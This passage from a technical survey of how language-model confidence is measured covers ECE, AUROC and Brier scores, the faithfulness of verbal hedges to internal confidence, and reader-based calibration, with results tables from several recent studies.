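| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
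| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.880 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.042 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |

For GPT-4.1, the token signal has less than half the ECE of the hedges but separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Across all the models, ECE and AUROC for hedges were almost uncorrelated, so a model can rank well on one metric and poorly on the other.

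Qwen3-0.6B gets one question in four right, yet its hedges have a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1's. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, that the judging model gave such responses low confidence, and that many of them were wrong. Part of the small models' AUROC therefore comes from the judge giving bad responses low confidence, whether or not they contain a hedge. The team tested the judge only on a small scale, with short sentences such as "Laura believes it is probable that ...". They also dropped 17% of responses on average because a program could not extract the answer or the confidence.

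The token signal was also at a disadvantage because it averages over the explanation as well as the answer letter. As with the sentence about Canberra, predictable words can outweigh uncertainty about the one token that matters.

The effect of post-training also depends on the signal. Tao and colleagues' full results show that post-training lowered the ECE of the stated numbers and raised the ECE of the token probabilities in all six pairs of base and post-trained Qwen3 models, although they conclude that it improves all three signals. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the ECE of the stated numbers fell from 0.335 to 0.266, while that of the token probabilities rose from 0.270 to 0.292. A developer who checked only one of these two signals would reach the opposite conclusion about calibration from a developer who checked only the other.

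Sampling agreement did better than any of the three single-response signals on some models. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, comparing the answer with ten further samples gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, while the best single-response signal gave 0.149 and 0.705.

In a newer comparison, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) ranked the signals differently. They had Qwen3-32B classify texts from four datasets, including film reviews and shopping searches. Agreement among four samples had the worst ECE, 0.296, followed by token probability at 0.283 and stated confidence at 0.235. Asking for the two most likely labels, each with a probability, lowered the ECE to 0.202. The small number of samples may explain part of the difference from Tao's result. A baseline that assigned confidence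 at random had an ECE of 0.223, lower than that of stated confidence, even though its AUROC of 0.482 shows that it did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The model that always gives the same number

Random numbers can have a lower ECE than a model's own stated confidence because ECE does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the extreme case, as with the ten answers all given at 0.6, a model always states its overall accuracy. If GPT-4.1 had written "79%" after every MMLU-Pro answer, its ECE would have been about zero, lower than that of any signal from any of the 80 models, but no reader could have used the number to decide which answers to check.

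Something similar may already affect published results. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. If this holds for the numerical confidences in Tao's study, Gemma 2B averaged about 92% confidence with 15% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 averaged about 97% confidence with 79% accuracy. Most of the difference between their ECEs, 0.767 and 0.176, would then come from GPT-4.1's higher accuracy, because their average confidences were similar. Tao and colleagues argue that good calibration is not just a by-product of accuracy. Their example is Qwen3-235B with reasoning, which they describe as only 67% accurate, but their results table lists its accuracy as 88%, second among all 80 models.

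The Brier score deals with the constant answer better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Put all the answers that share a confidence $c_k$ into one group, let $n_k$ be the size of the group and $a_k$ its accuracy, and let $\bar a$ be the accuracy over all $n$ answers. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

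The first part penalizes miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, rewards sorting the answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The last depends only on how many answers are right. For the ten answers scored earlier, with five at 0.9 and five at 0.6, the parts are 0.025, 0.040 and 0.240, which gives the Brier score of 0.225. If all ten were given 0.6, the penalty and reward would both be zero and the score would be 0.240. To get a better score on the same answers, a model has to distinguish which ones are more likely to be right.

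AUROC also detects a model that always states the same confidence, giving it a score of 0.5, but it has the opposite weakness of ignoring the numbers' absolute values. Subtracting 30 points from every stated confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, although a reader who took the numbers literally would then make different decisions.

Neither score shows which of two models has the more informative confidence. The last term of the Brier score favours accurate models regardless of the confidence they express. A model that is right 95% of the time and always writes "95%" scores 0.0475. One that is right 60% of the time, and correctly gives half its answers 80% and half 40%, scores a worse 0.20, even though only the second model's confidence helps a reader tell which answers are more likely to be right. For a fair comparison, an analyst can subtract this last term, $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, or score both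 kinds of confidence on the same answers.

### Errors that cancel out

An average can also hide errors in particular groups of questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about common drugs and 1,000 about rare ones, and states 80% confidence each time. It is right 95% of the time on the common drugs and 65% on the rare ones. Its ECE is zero, but patients who ask about rare drugs get a number that is 15 points too high. A good AUROC would not rule this problem out, because the model could vary its confidence within each group and still be 15 points too low on common drugs and 15 points too high on rare ones.

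Real models differ in this way across subjects. In Tao's study, the AUROC of the hedges was on average more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Accuracy varies even more between tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts. A version that always stated 48% confidence would have an ECE of zero on the first and about 0.28 on the second. Testing on several sets can therefore expose a model that states the same confidence on every question, but only if analysts report the results for each set separately.

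Computing the scores separately for each group is the obvious remedy, and the classical metrics allow it, but it needs much more data because small samples make ECE too high. A model that gives 50% confidence and is right half the time in the long run will often get four or seven answers right in a sample of ten. ECE ignores the direction of these errors, so they do not average out across samples. The model's expected ECE is 0.12 with ten answers, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. Dividing a test by subject, by language and then into ten confidence bins can therefore make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated in many of the cells.

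Wide bins cause the opposite error. Suppose a model states 82% confidence for half its answers, of which 92% are right, and 88% for the other half, of which 78% are right. Both values fall in the bin from 80% to 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. Bins narrow enough to separate the two values would show an average gap of 10 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who cite 2019 work by Kumar and colleagues on the bias of ECE, add that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

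ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% has an ECE of zero. If it instead says 51% when it is right and 49% when it is wrong, each confidence is 0.49 away from the accuracy of its bin, so the ECE is 0.49. The second model is more informative, with an AUROC of 1, and no reader would notice the difference in tone. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this jump, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the second model, this distance is at most 0.01, because changing every confidence to 50% would calibrate it perfectly. The Brier score is also stable, falling only from 0.25 to 0.24.

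### Eight numbers

Bins are easier to choose for stated confidence because models use very few distinct numbers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used just eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Across the four datasets, the five most common values accounted for 92% of all stated confidences on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. An analyst can avoid arbitrary boundaries by giving each value its own bin, but the bins for rare values then hold too few answers for a reliable estimate.

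The clustering limits what a user can do with the stated confidences. Suppose a company wants to accept only the more confident labels and send the rest to staff. With Qwen3-32B on SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels leaves the others 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company has to reject 39.7%, because no stated value lies between those two thresholds. A low ECE would not help, since answers with a stated confidence of 95% could be right exactly 95% of the time while more than half of all answers still shared a single confidence value.

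Using few confidence values can also distort comparisons between methods. Confidence scores are commonly evaluated by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measuring the area under the curve. Scores with few values produce few points, and many analysts join them with straight lines, although a user cannot choose thresholds in between. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when evaluated this way, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, which show only the thresholds that exist.

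Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95%" with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit, and 1 for 5 as the second, the confidence becomes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92%. The result is approximate because the second digit's probabilities come only from the number the model wrote. On SST-2 the method raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and the company could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. The finer scale hardly improved the quality of the confidence. Averaged over the four datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670 and the ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also only partly meets the original aim, because a reader still sees "95%".

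### Answers without a fixed form

Scoring words this way assumes that each response makes one claim and that the claim is right or wrong. A user who asks about a drug's side effects may get a paragraph with five claims, one of them outdated and two covered by a single "probably". Before computing any score, an analyst has to decide where each claim begins, which claims the hedge covers, and whether an outdated claim counts as wrong. Different decisions produce different calibration errors for the same text.

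Wang and colleagues study a simpler version of the problem, in which the question has one reference answer but the model can phrase its reply freely. In their method, Sem-ECE, GPT-5.4 groups 50 answers by meaning, much as Nakkiran's team did, but Wang and colleagues pay more attention to the effects of having few samples.

The largest group's share of the samples tends to overstate how likely the model is to give that answer. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, 50 samples will rarely split 25 to 25, and the larger group will hold about 56% of them on average, which is six points too high. The second version of Sem-ECE avoids this by using half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share, which gives 50% on average in this example. It repeats the split ten times and averages the results. When one answer clearly dominates, the two versions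 give almost the same confidence.

The team tested five commercial models on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things. They compared both versions with stated confidence, averaged over the same 50 answers. A selection of the ECEs:

| Questions and model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement, same samples | Agreement, separate halves |
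|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| PopQA, Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Agreement measured on separate halves had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. Even the lowest ECE in the experiment was poor, at 0.172, so these models repeat wrong answers far too consistently for agreement to serve as a probability of being right. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer about 84% of the time and was right 48% of the time.

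Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that agreement was usually closer to accuracy than stated confidence was, which is narrower than their conclusion that Sem-ECE evaluates calibration better than stated confidence does. Reporting a smaller error does not make an evaluation method better. In their own theory, when the probabilities of the two leading answers differ by roughly 9 to 20 points, splitting the samples should give a lower ECE than reusing them, but one further from the value that unlimited sampling would give. The comparison with stated confidence also counted missing or unreadable values as 100%, which can only have raised the average stated confidence of models that were already overconfident.

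GPT-5.4 also grouped the answers, including its own, so any systematic mistake it makes in judging whether two answers mean the same thing will affect the confidence scores. This may be a minor source of error for questions with a short reference answer, but it would be harder to avoid with longer answers, because two paragraphs can agree on four claims and differ on the fifth.

Sem-ECE can measure calibration without access to token probabilities, but its score does not account for the hedges a reader sees. For a reader, this is the larger limitation, and the method of Nakkiran's team shares it.

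## The view that words should match the model's internal confidence

An analyst can compare a model's hedges with its sampling agreement without needing an answer key. Suppose a model that is asked repeatedly for a date answers "1961" about half the time and gives other years the rest of the time. An unhedged reply of "1961" would hide how easily the model could have named another year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that the reply should convey this uncertainty even if 1961 is correct, and that hedging a claim the model makes every time is also a fault.

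### One answer against twenty others

Yona's team splits a response into assertions. A reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" contains two, one flat and one hedged. Each assertion $A$ gets two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only from the response $R$ to the question $Q$:

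$$\mathrm{dec}(A;R,Q)=\Pr[A \text{ is true}\mid R,Q]$$

For the internal confidence of a model $M$, the analyst asks the question $k$ more times and counts how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict $A$:

$$\mathrm{conf}_M(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers, over all the assertions $\mathcal{A}(R)$ in the response:

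$$\mathrm{faithfulness}_M(R;Q)=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A;R,Q)-\mathrm{conf}_M(A)\bigr|$$

Because the formula counts contradictions rather than exact matches, differences in detail do not look like doubt. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" are different answers to where Obama was born, but they don't conflict. The experiments used 20 extra answers per question, and a second language model, Gemini Ultra, acted as judge: it extracted the assertions, scored their decisiveness and looked for contradictions. In one of the examples in its instructions, an answer that begins "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8. With that value, the question about the date works out as follows:

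| Samples that contradict "1961" | Internal confidence | Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | "1961" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | "I think it was 1961" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | A hedge read as 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| None | 1.0 | "1961" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None | 1.0 | A hedge read as 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these scores depends on the true date. If all 20 samples agree on a false date, stating that date without a hedge still scores 1, while a hedge that would have warned the reader scores 0.5.

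### From one answer to a whole model

A plain average of faithfulness over many questions favours models whose answers rarely vary. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness on each question equals its internal confidence. If its internal confidence averages 0.9, it scores 0.9 without ever adjusting its wording.

To compare models more fairly, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then give all ten bins equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG:

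$$\mathrm{cMFG}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\operatorname{mean}\{\mathrm{faithfulness}_M(R_i;Q_i) : \mathrm{conf}_M(R_i)\in \text{bin } b\}$$

If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness scores in the confidence bins are roughly 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and their mean is 0.5. Researchers compare cMFG scores with this baseline.

Other wordings that ignore internal confidence can score higher than 0.5. If every answer carried a hedge read as 50%, the gap would average 0.25 across the bins and cMFG would be about 0.75. Yona's team says that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5, but that is true only if the level is always either 0 or 1. Levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A cMFG of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore shows that a model hedges some answers, but not that it hedges the ones in which its internal confidence is low.

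Empty bins cause a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of the metric that fills them with 0.5. If a model's internal confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, six of the ten bins are empty, and perfectly faithful wording would score only 0.70. The paper proposes a corrected metric, cMFG*, which ranked the paper's methods in the same order as the original metric. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses cMFG* and describes it as weighting the bins by their width.

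### The models of 2024

Yona's team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini, all long since replaced, on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. They tried to remove ambiguous questions so that any variation in the answers would come from the model rather than the question.

With a plain prompt, cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57 for every model on both sets. None of the models hedged, although even the highest average internal confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. Asking the models to hedge when they were uncertain helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and no other combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.63. Adding worked examples to the request raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53.

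Since constant hedging could reach 0.75, the 0.70 is weak evidence of faithful wording. Plots of decisiveness against internal confidence are more informative. The correlation was weak in two of the best-scoring combinations, where the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and flatly stated others they often contradicted. Asking a model to hedge could also change its answer. In one example, a model given the plain prompt stated flatly that Harold Pinter wrote the film *The Dress*, but with the hedging prompt it answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

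### Checking the judge

A faithfulness score depends on how accurately the judge model interprets hedges. In 2024 the evidence for that accuracy was a comparison on 100 answers, in which Gemini Ultra's scores broadly agreed with a survey of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran a stricter test by inserting hedges from the same survey into 300 answers to PopQA questions and comparing the judge's scores with the survey averages. Scores from the earlier set-up correlated at only 0.210 with those averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash with new instructions reached 0.665, and 0.680 on 800 longer texts that people had rated. Gemini Ultra was not among the candidate judges, so the low correlation for the earlier set-up may be partly due to the change of model.

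The main result of 2024 still holds after this check, because the plain prompt produced no hedges for the judge to misread. The scores for hedged answers are less reliable. Even a correlation of 0.665 accounts for less than half of the variation in human ratings, so the newer scores are better suited to comparing averages than to assessing single sentences. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* later reported a correlation of 0.884 for short answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

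### What ordinary prompts achieve

Liu and colleagues used the new judge to test 16 models on up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, common sense and the detection of false answers. They either did not ask the models to express uncertainty or added one of four short requests, such as to hedge precisely or to convey confidence "as a human would".

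Without a request to hedge, average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and most answers contained no hedging. With the best of the five prompts for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No single wording was best for all models. Larger models scored slightly higher than smaller ones in the same family, and the two base models scored lower than their instruction-tuned versions, at least when each dataset got its best prompt. Post-training seems to have made these models better at following a request to hedge, although it had worsened GPT-4's calibration on answer letters.

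Longer and more inventive prompts added little. The team tried 12 strategies on five models and three sets of factual questions. The strategies included worked examples, a shy persona, a promised reward and a story about a recent damaging mistake. The best raised a model's average by at most 0.08 over the basic request to hedge, and none helped in every case.

### Methods built for accuracy

Liu and colleagues also tested whether methods meant to bring confidence into line with accuracy make the wording more faithful. They combined three such methods with the basic request, using four models and four datasets:

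| Method | What it does | Range of cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request only | Asks the model to hedge when uncertain | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | Uses the temperature with the best ECE on 1,000 held-out examples | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) | Has the model list facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | Computes confidence from token probabilities, giving relevant tokens more weight | 0.10 to 0.17 |

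They conclude that accuracy-based calibration can harm faithfulness, but the evidence for temperature scaling is mixed. With temperature scaling, cMFG rose in eight of the 16 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in three.

SAR calculates a number from an answer without rewriting it, so worse wording cannot explain its low scores. They probably mean that this number does not match the decisiveness of the text, as was often true of other estimates of internal confidence in the same study. An answer with an internal confidence of 0.5 scores at least 0.5 however the model words it, and an evenly weighted cMFG cannot fall below about 0.2, whether every bin contains answers or empty bins are filled with 0.5. Yet all the SAR scores, and seven of the 16 for FaR, are below 0.2, which suggests that the confidences fell into only a few bins and that the averages left out the empty ones. FaR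 does change what the model writes, so it is better evidence that a method aimed at accuracy can make wording less faithful, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Prompts about self-knowledge

The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name is a way of writing prompts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each of three strategies based on metacognition, the psychological term for awareness of one's own thinking. One strategy asks the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another describes it as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning an accurate sense of its own certainty. The most successful adds a list of hedges with probabilities to that description, and Liu and colleagues used it for their main results on 14 instruction-tuned models. A selection of the averages over ten datasets:

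| Model | No request | Basic request | Best ordinary prompt per dataset | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

All 14 models improved, from scores between 0.39 and 0.60 with the basic request to scores between 0.63 and 0.69 with MetaFaith. Tulu 3 70B had the largest relative gain, 61%. Accuracy fell by three or four points for four models and stayed the same or rose for the others. Three graduate students also compared sets of responses from three models to 40 questions, without knowing which prompt had produced each set. Over the 120 comparisons, the students preferred how the MetaFaith responses communicated confidence 83% of the time.

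One dataset exaggerates some of these gains. On HaluEval, which asks whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 with every ordinary prompt and 0.68 with MetaFaith. Without HaluEval, the model's average gain over the basic request falls from 0.12 to 0.06.

In a test of four models on PopQA, the list of hedges, without any mention of metacognition, accounted for between half and three-quarters of the full prompt's gain. GPT-4o-Mini, for example, rose from 0.57 to about 0.69 with the list and to 0.75 with the full prompt. The list gives 17 phrases with their average probabilities in the survey, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.22 for "we doubt". The judge's instructions include several of the same phrases with nearly the same values. This overlap is useful if human readers interpret the phrases the same way, but it means that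 a higher score may reflect a better match with the judge's vocabulary as well as better use of internal confidence.

Dropping the shared dictionary and reading each hedge by the model's own usage would not solve the problem, because that usage changes from task to task, as Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

All 14 MetaFaith averages remain below 0.75, the score a model would get by always saying "fifty-fifty" if its answers covered every level of confidence. Fine-tuned models have scored slightly higher. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a 13-billion-parameter model trained to add hedges based on its internal confidence scored 0.78 to 0.80 on PopQA, depending on the set of hedges.

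### Answers that are consistently unsure

When internal confidence is measured by agreement between samples, consistent doubt can count as confidence. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini who wrote *The New Troy*, a book by Alexandre Dumas. It replied that the author "is uncertain", and nearly all the further samples also called the author uncertain, unknown or unconfirmed. Because the samples agreed, the internal confidence came out as 1.0. The judge gave the wording a decisiveness of 0.35, so the reply also had a faithfulness of only 0.35. A reader would have correctly understood the doubt that the model expressed almost every time, but the paper presents the reply as a case of underconfident wording.

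A related weakness of the original method is that its instructions treat a reply that avoids the question as not contradicting anything. If a model names a date once and then declines to answer in all 20 samples, the method measures its internal confidence in the date as 1 and rewards it for stating the date without hedging. This matters most on obscure questions, where hedging or declining is most warranted.

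### Faithful and false

The main objection to this view is that it rewards confident error. If Claude Opus 4.6 had faithfully put its 84% sampling agreement on SimpleQA into words, readers would have taken its answers to be 36 points more certain than its accuracy justified. In general, if a group of answers has decisiveness $d$, internal confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, then

$$|d-a|\le|d-c|+|c-a|$$

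When a model's words match its internal confidence, they are exactly as well calibrated as that confidence, which in chat models is often poorly calibrated. Matching the two does not reduce the gap between internal confidence and accuracy.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues defended faithfulness with a thought experiment in which a model trained on conspiracy forums repeats a falsehood every time it is asked. If calibration makes the model write "I'm really not sure", its words misrepresent its internal state. They also argued that scoring words by accuracy is too demanding, because a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, whereas its internal confidence is always available in principle.

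The thought experiment shows that honesty and accuracy can conflict, but a person asking the conspiracy model about vaccines would still be better off with the hedge. The second argument holds only in the extreme case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that confidence scores typically separate right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85, which is far from perfect but enough for calibrated hedges to differ usefully between answers.

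The 2026 paper gives a better reply, which is that confident errors are "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can remove. It treats faithfulness as a complement to factual accuracy and redefines a hallucination as an error stated with confidence. The paper accepts that the false date all 20 samples agree on is still a hallucination under this definition, even though the model reported its state faithfully. It also argues that hedging is better than declining to answer. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors to 5% by declining to answer discarded 52% of the right answers, which hedging would have kept. This is a good argument for hedging, but it applies equally to hedges that match the model's accuracy rather than its internal confidence.

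The case for separate scores is stronger, because they can show the source of a model's overconfidence when accuracy alone cannot. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions without hedging and get 50 right. Judged by accuracy, their wording is equally overconfident. When asked again, the first model contradicts each of its answers in half the samples, while the second repeats each one every time. The first has a faithfulness of 0.5, and hedging based on its sampling agreement would lower its average decisiveness to its accuracy. The second has a faithfulness of 1, and more sampling would give no reason to hedge. Correcting its wording would require outside information, such as a record of which answers were wrong.

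## The view that what counts is what readers conclude

The third view counts a text as calibrated if its readers come away with beliefs that are right as often as the readers expect, or make good decisions based on it. It focuses on readers because a hedge can match a model's internal confidence and still fail to warn anyone. For example, if a 300-word explanation contains one "probably" near the middle, a reader may well finish it convinced.

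Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned this idea into a definition and a training method for long answers, where a paragraph contains many claims and has no single confidence. A reader with a particular question needs only a probability for each possible answer to it, however many other claims the paragraph contains.

### A definition that runs through the reader

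Suppose a doctor asks a model for a clinical note, and the model writes a text $z$. Later she faces a question $x$, such as which condition the patient has, and the true answer is $y$. Her forecast $f(x,z)$ gives a probability to each possible answer. Band and colleagues call the model linguistically calibrated for this reader if her forecasts are calibrated. In the version that corresponds to Guo's definition for classifiers, this means

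$$\Pr\Bigl(Y=\arg\max_{y} f(X,Z)_y \;\Big|\; \max_{y} f(X,Z)_y=\beta\Bigr)=\beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The reader's confidence here is the probability she gives to the answer she thinks most likely. An analyst can bin her forecasts by confidence and compute ECE as usual, which gives the reader ECE. Calibration in this sense depends on the model, the reader and the set of questions, so the same paragraph can be calibrated for a doctor and miscalibrated for her patient.

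The definition matters because calibration is linked to decision-making, as Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021. For example, a reader who can either answer or say "I don't know" might lose nothing for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining. At confidence $p$ she expects to lose $1-p$ by answering, so she should answer only when $p$ is above 0.7. On the quiz forum, where answers marked 90% were right 60% of the time, a reader who trusts the 90% will answer, expecting to lose 0.1, but will lose 0.4 on average. A reader who correctly gives those answers 60% will decline and lose 0.3. For choices of this kind, calibrated readers can predict their average loss, and no other confidence threshold would reduce it.

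Calibration alone does not make the loss small. Suppose two readers are both perfectly calibrated. The first gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, so always declines and loses 0.3 on average. The second gives half the answers an 80% chance and the other half 40%. This reader answers the first half, declines the rest and loses 0.25 on average.

### Scoring what readers do

Decision loss is the average penalty for the reader's choices. User studies also measure accuracy after advice, the share of questions people get right after seeing the model's answer. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject. In the following invented example, a reader sees 100 answers, 60 of them right, first in plain wording and then with hedges. The penalty for accepting a wrong answer is 1.

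| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy, if she looks up what she rejects | 64% | 88% |
| Accuracy, if she can only guess, and guesses wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Average loss, if looking up costs 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Average loss, if looking up costs 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

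The hedges are equally informative in every row, but whether they help her depends on what she can do instead of accepting an answer and what she gives up by doing it. A study that reported only how often she agreed with the model, 93% and then 60% of the time, could not show whether the hedges had helped.

### Training a model on its readers

Band and colleagues applied their definition to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. In the first stage, the model wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Anthropic's Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it had appeared. The researchers then trained Llama 2 on the merged paragraphs, so this stage only trained it to express sampling agreement in words.

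The second stage used reinforcement learning. Another language model turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph, Llama wrote the paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer:

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

A forecast of 0.75 for the correct answer gets a reward of −0.29, and a forecast of 0.05 gets −3.00. The scoring rule is proper, so the model maximises its expected reward by writing text that brings the reader's forecast to the true probabilities. Claude was too expensive to use as the reader throughout training, so two smaller models learned to imitate its forecasts. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other assigned each a probability.

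When asked which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the trained model gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *Tom Sawyer*, and 5% to all other books combined. The results below list accuracy first, then reader ECE. The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

| Questions and reader | Trained for correctness | First stage only | Both stages |
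|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, people | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| SciQ (science exams), Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |

The model in the first column is an easy baseline to beat because it was not trained to hedge. The simulated evaluation therefore set its confidence at 100%, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate. GPT-4 is harder to beat. When asked to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities, it answered 77.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but had a reader ECE of 0.212, about twice that of the much weaker Llama. The readers' forecasts for Llama covered a wide range and stayed close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so its low ECE did not come from stating one constant confidence.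 The calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects, and a gap of 34 points remained on the biomedical questions.

### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how ordinary explanations affect readers. In their two main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The team measured the model's own confidence by the token probability of the answer letter or, for trivia, the probability of "true" when the model judged its own answer. Participants did not see these numbers.

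| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers, matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers | AUROC, readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
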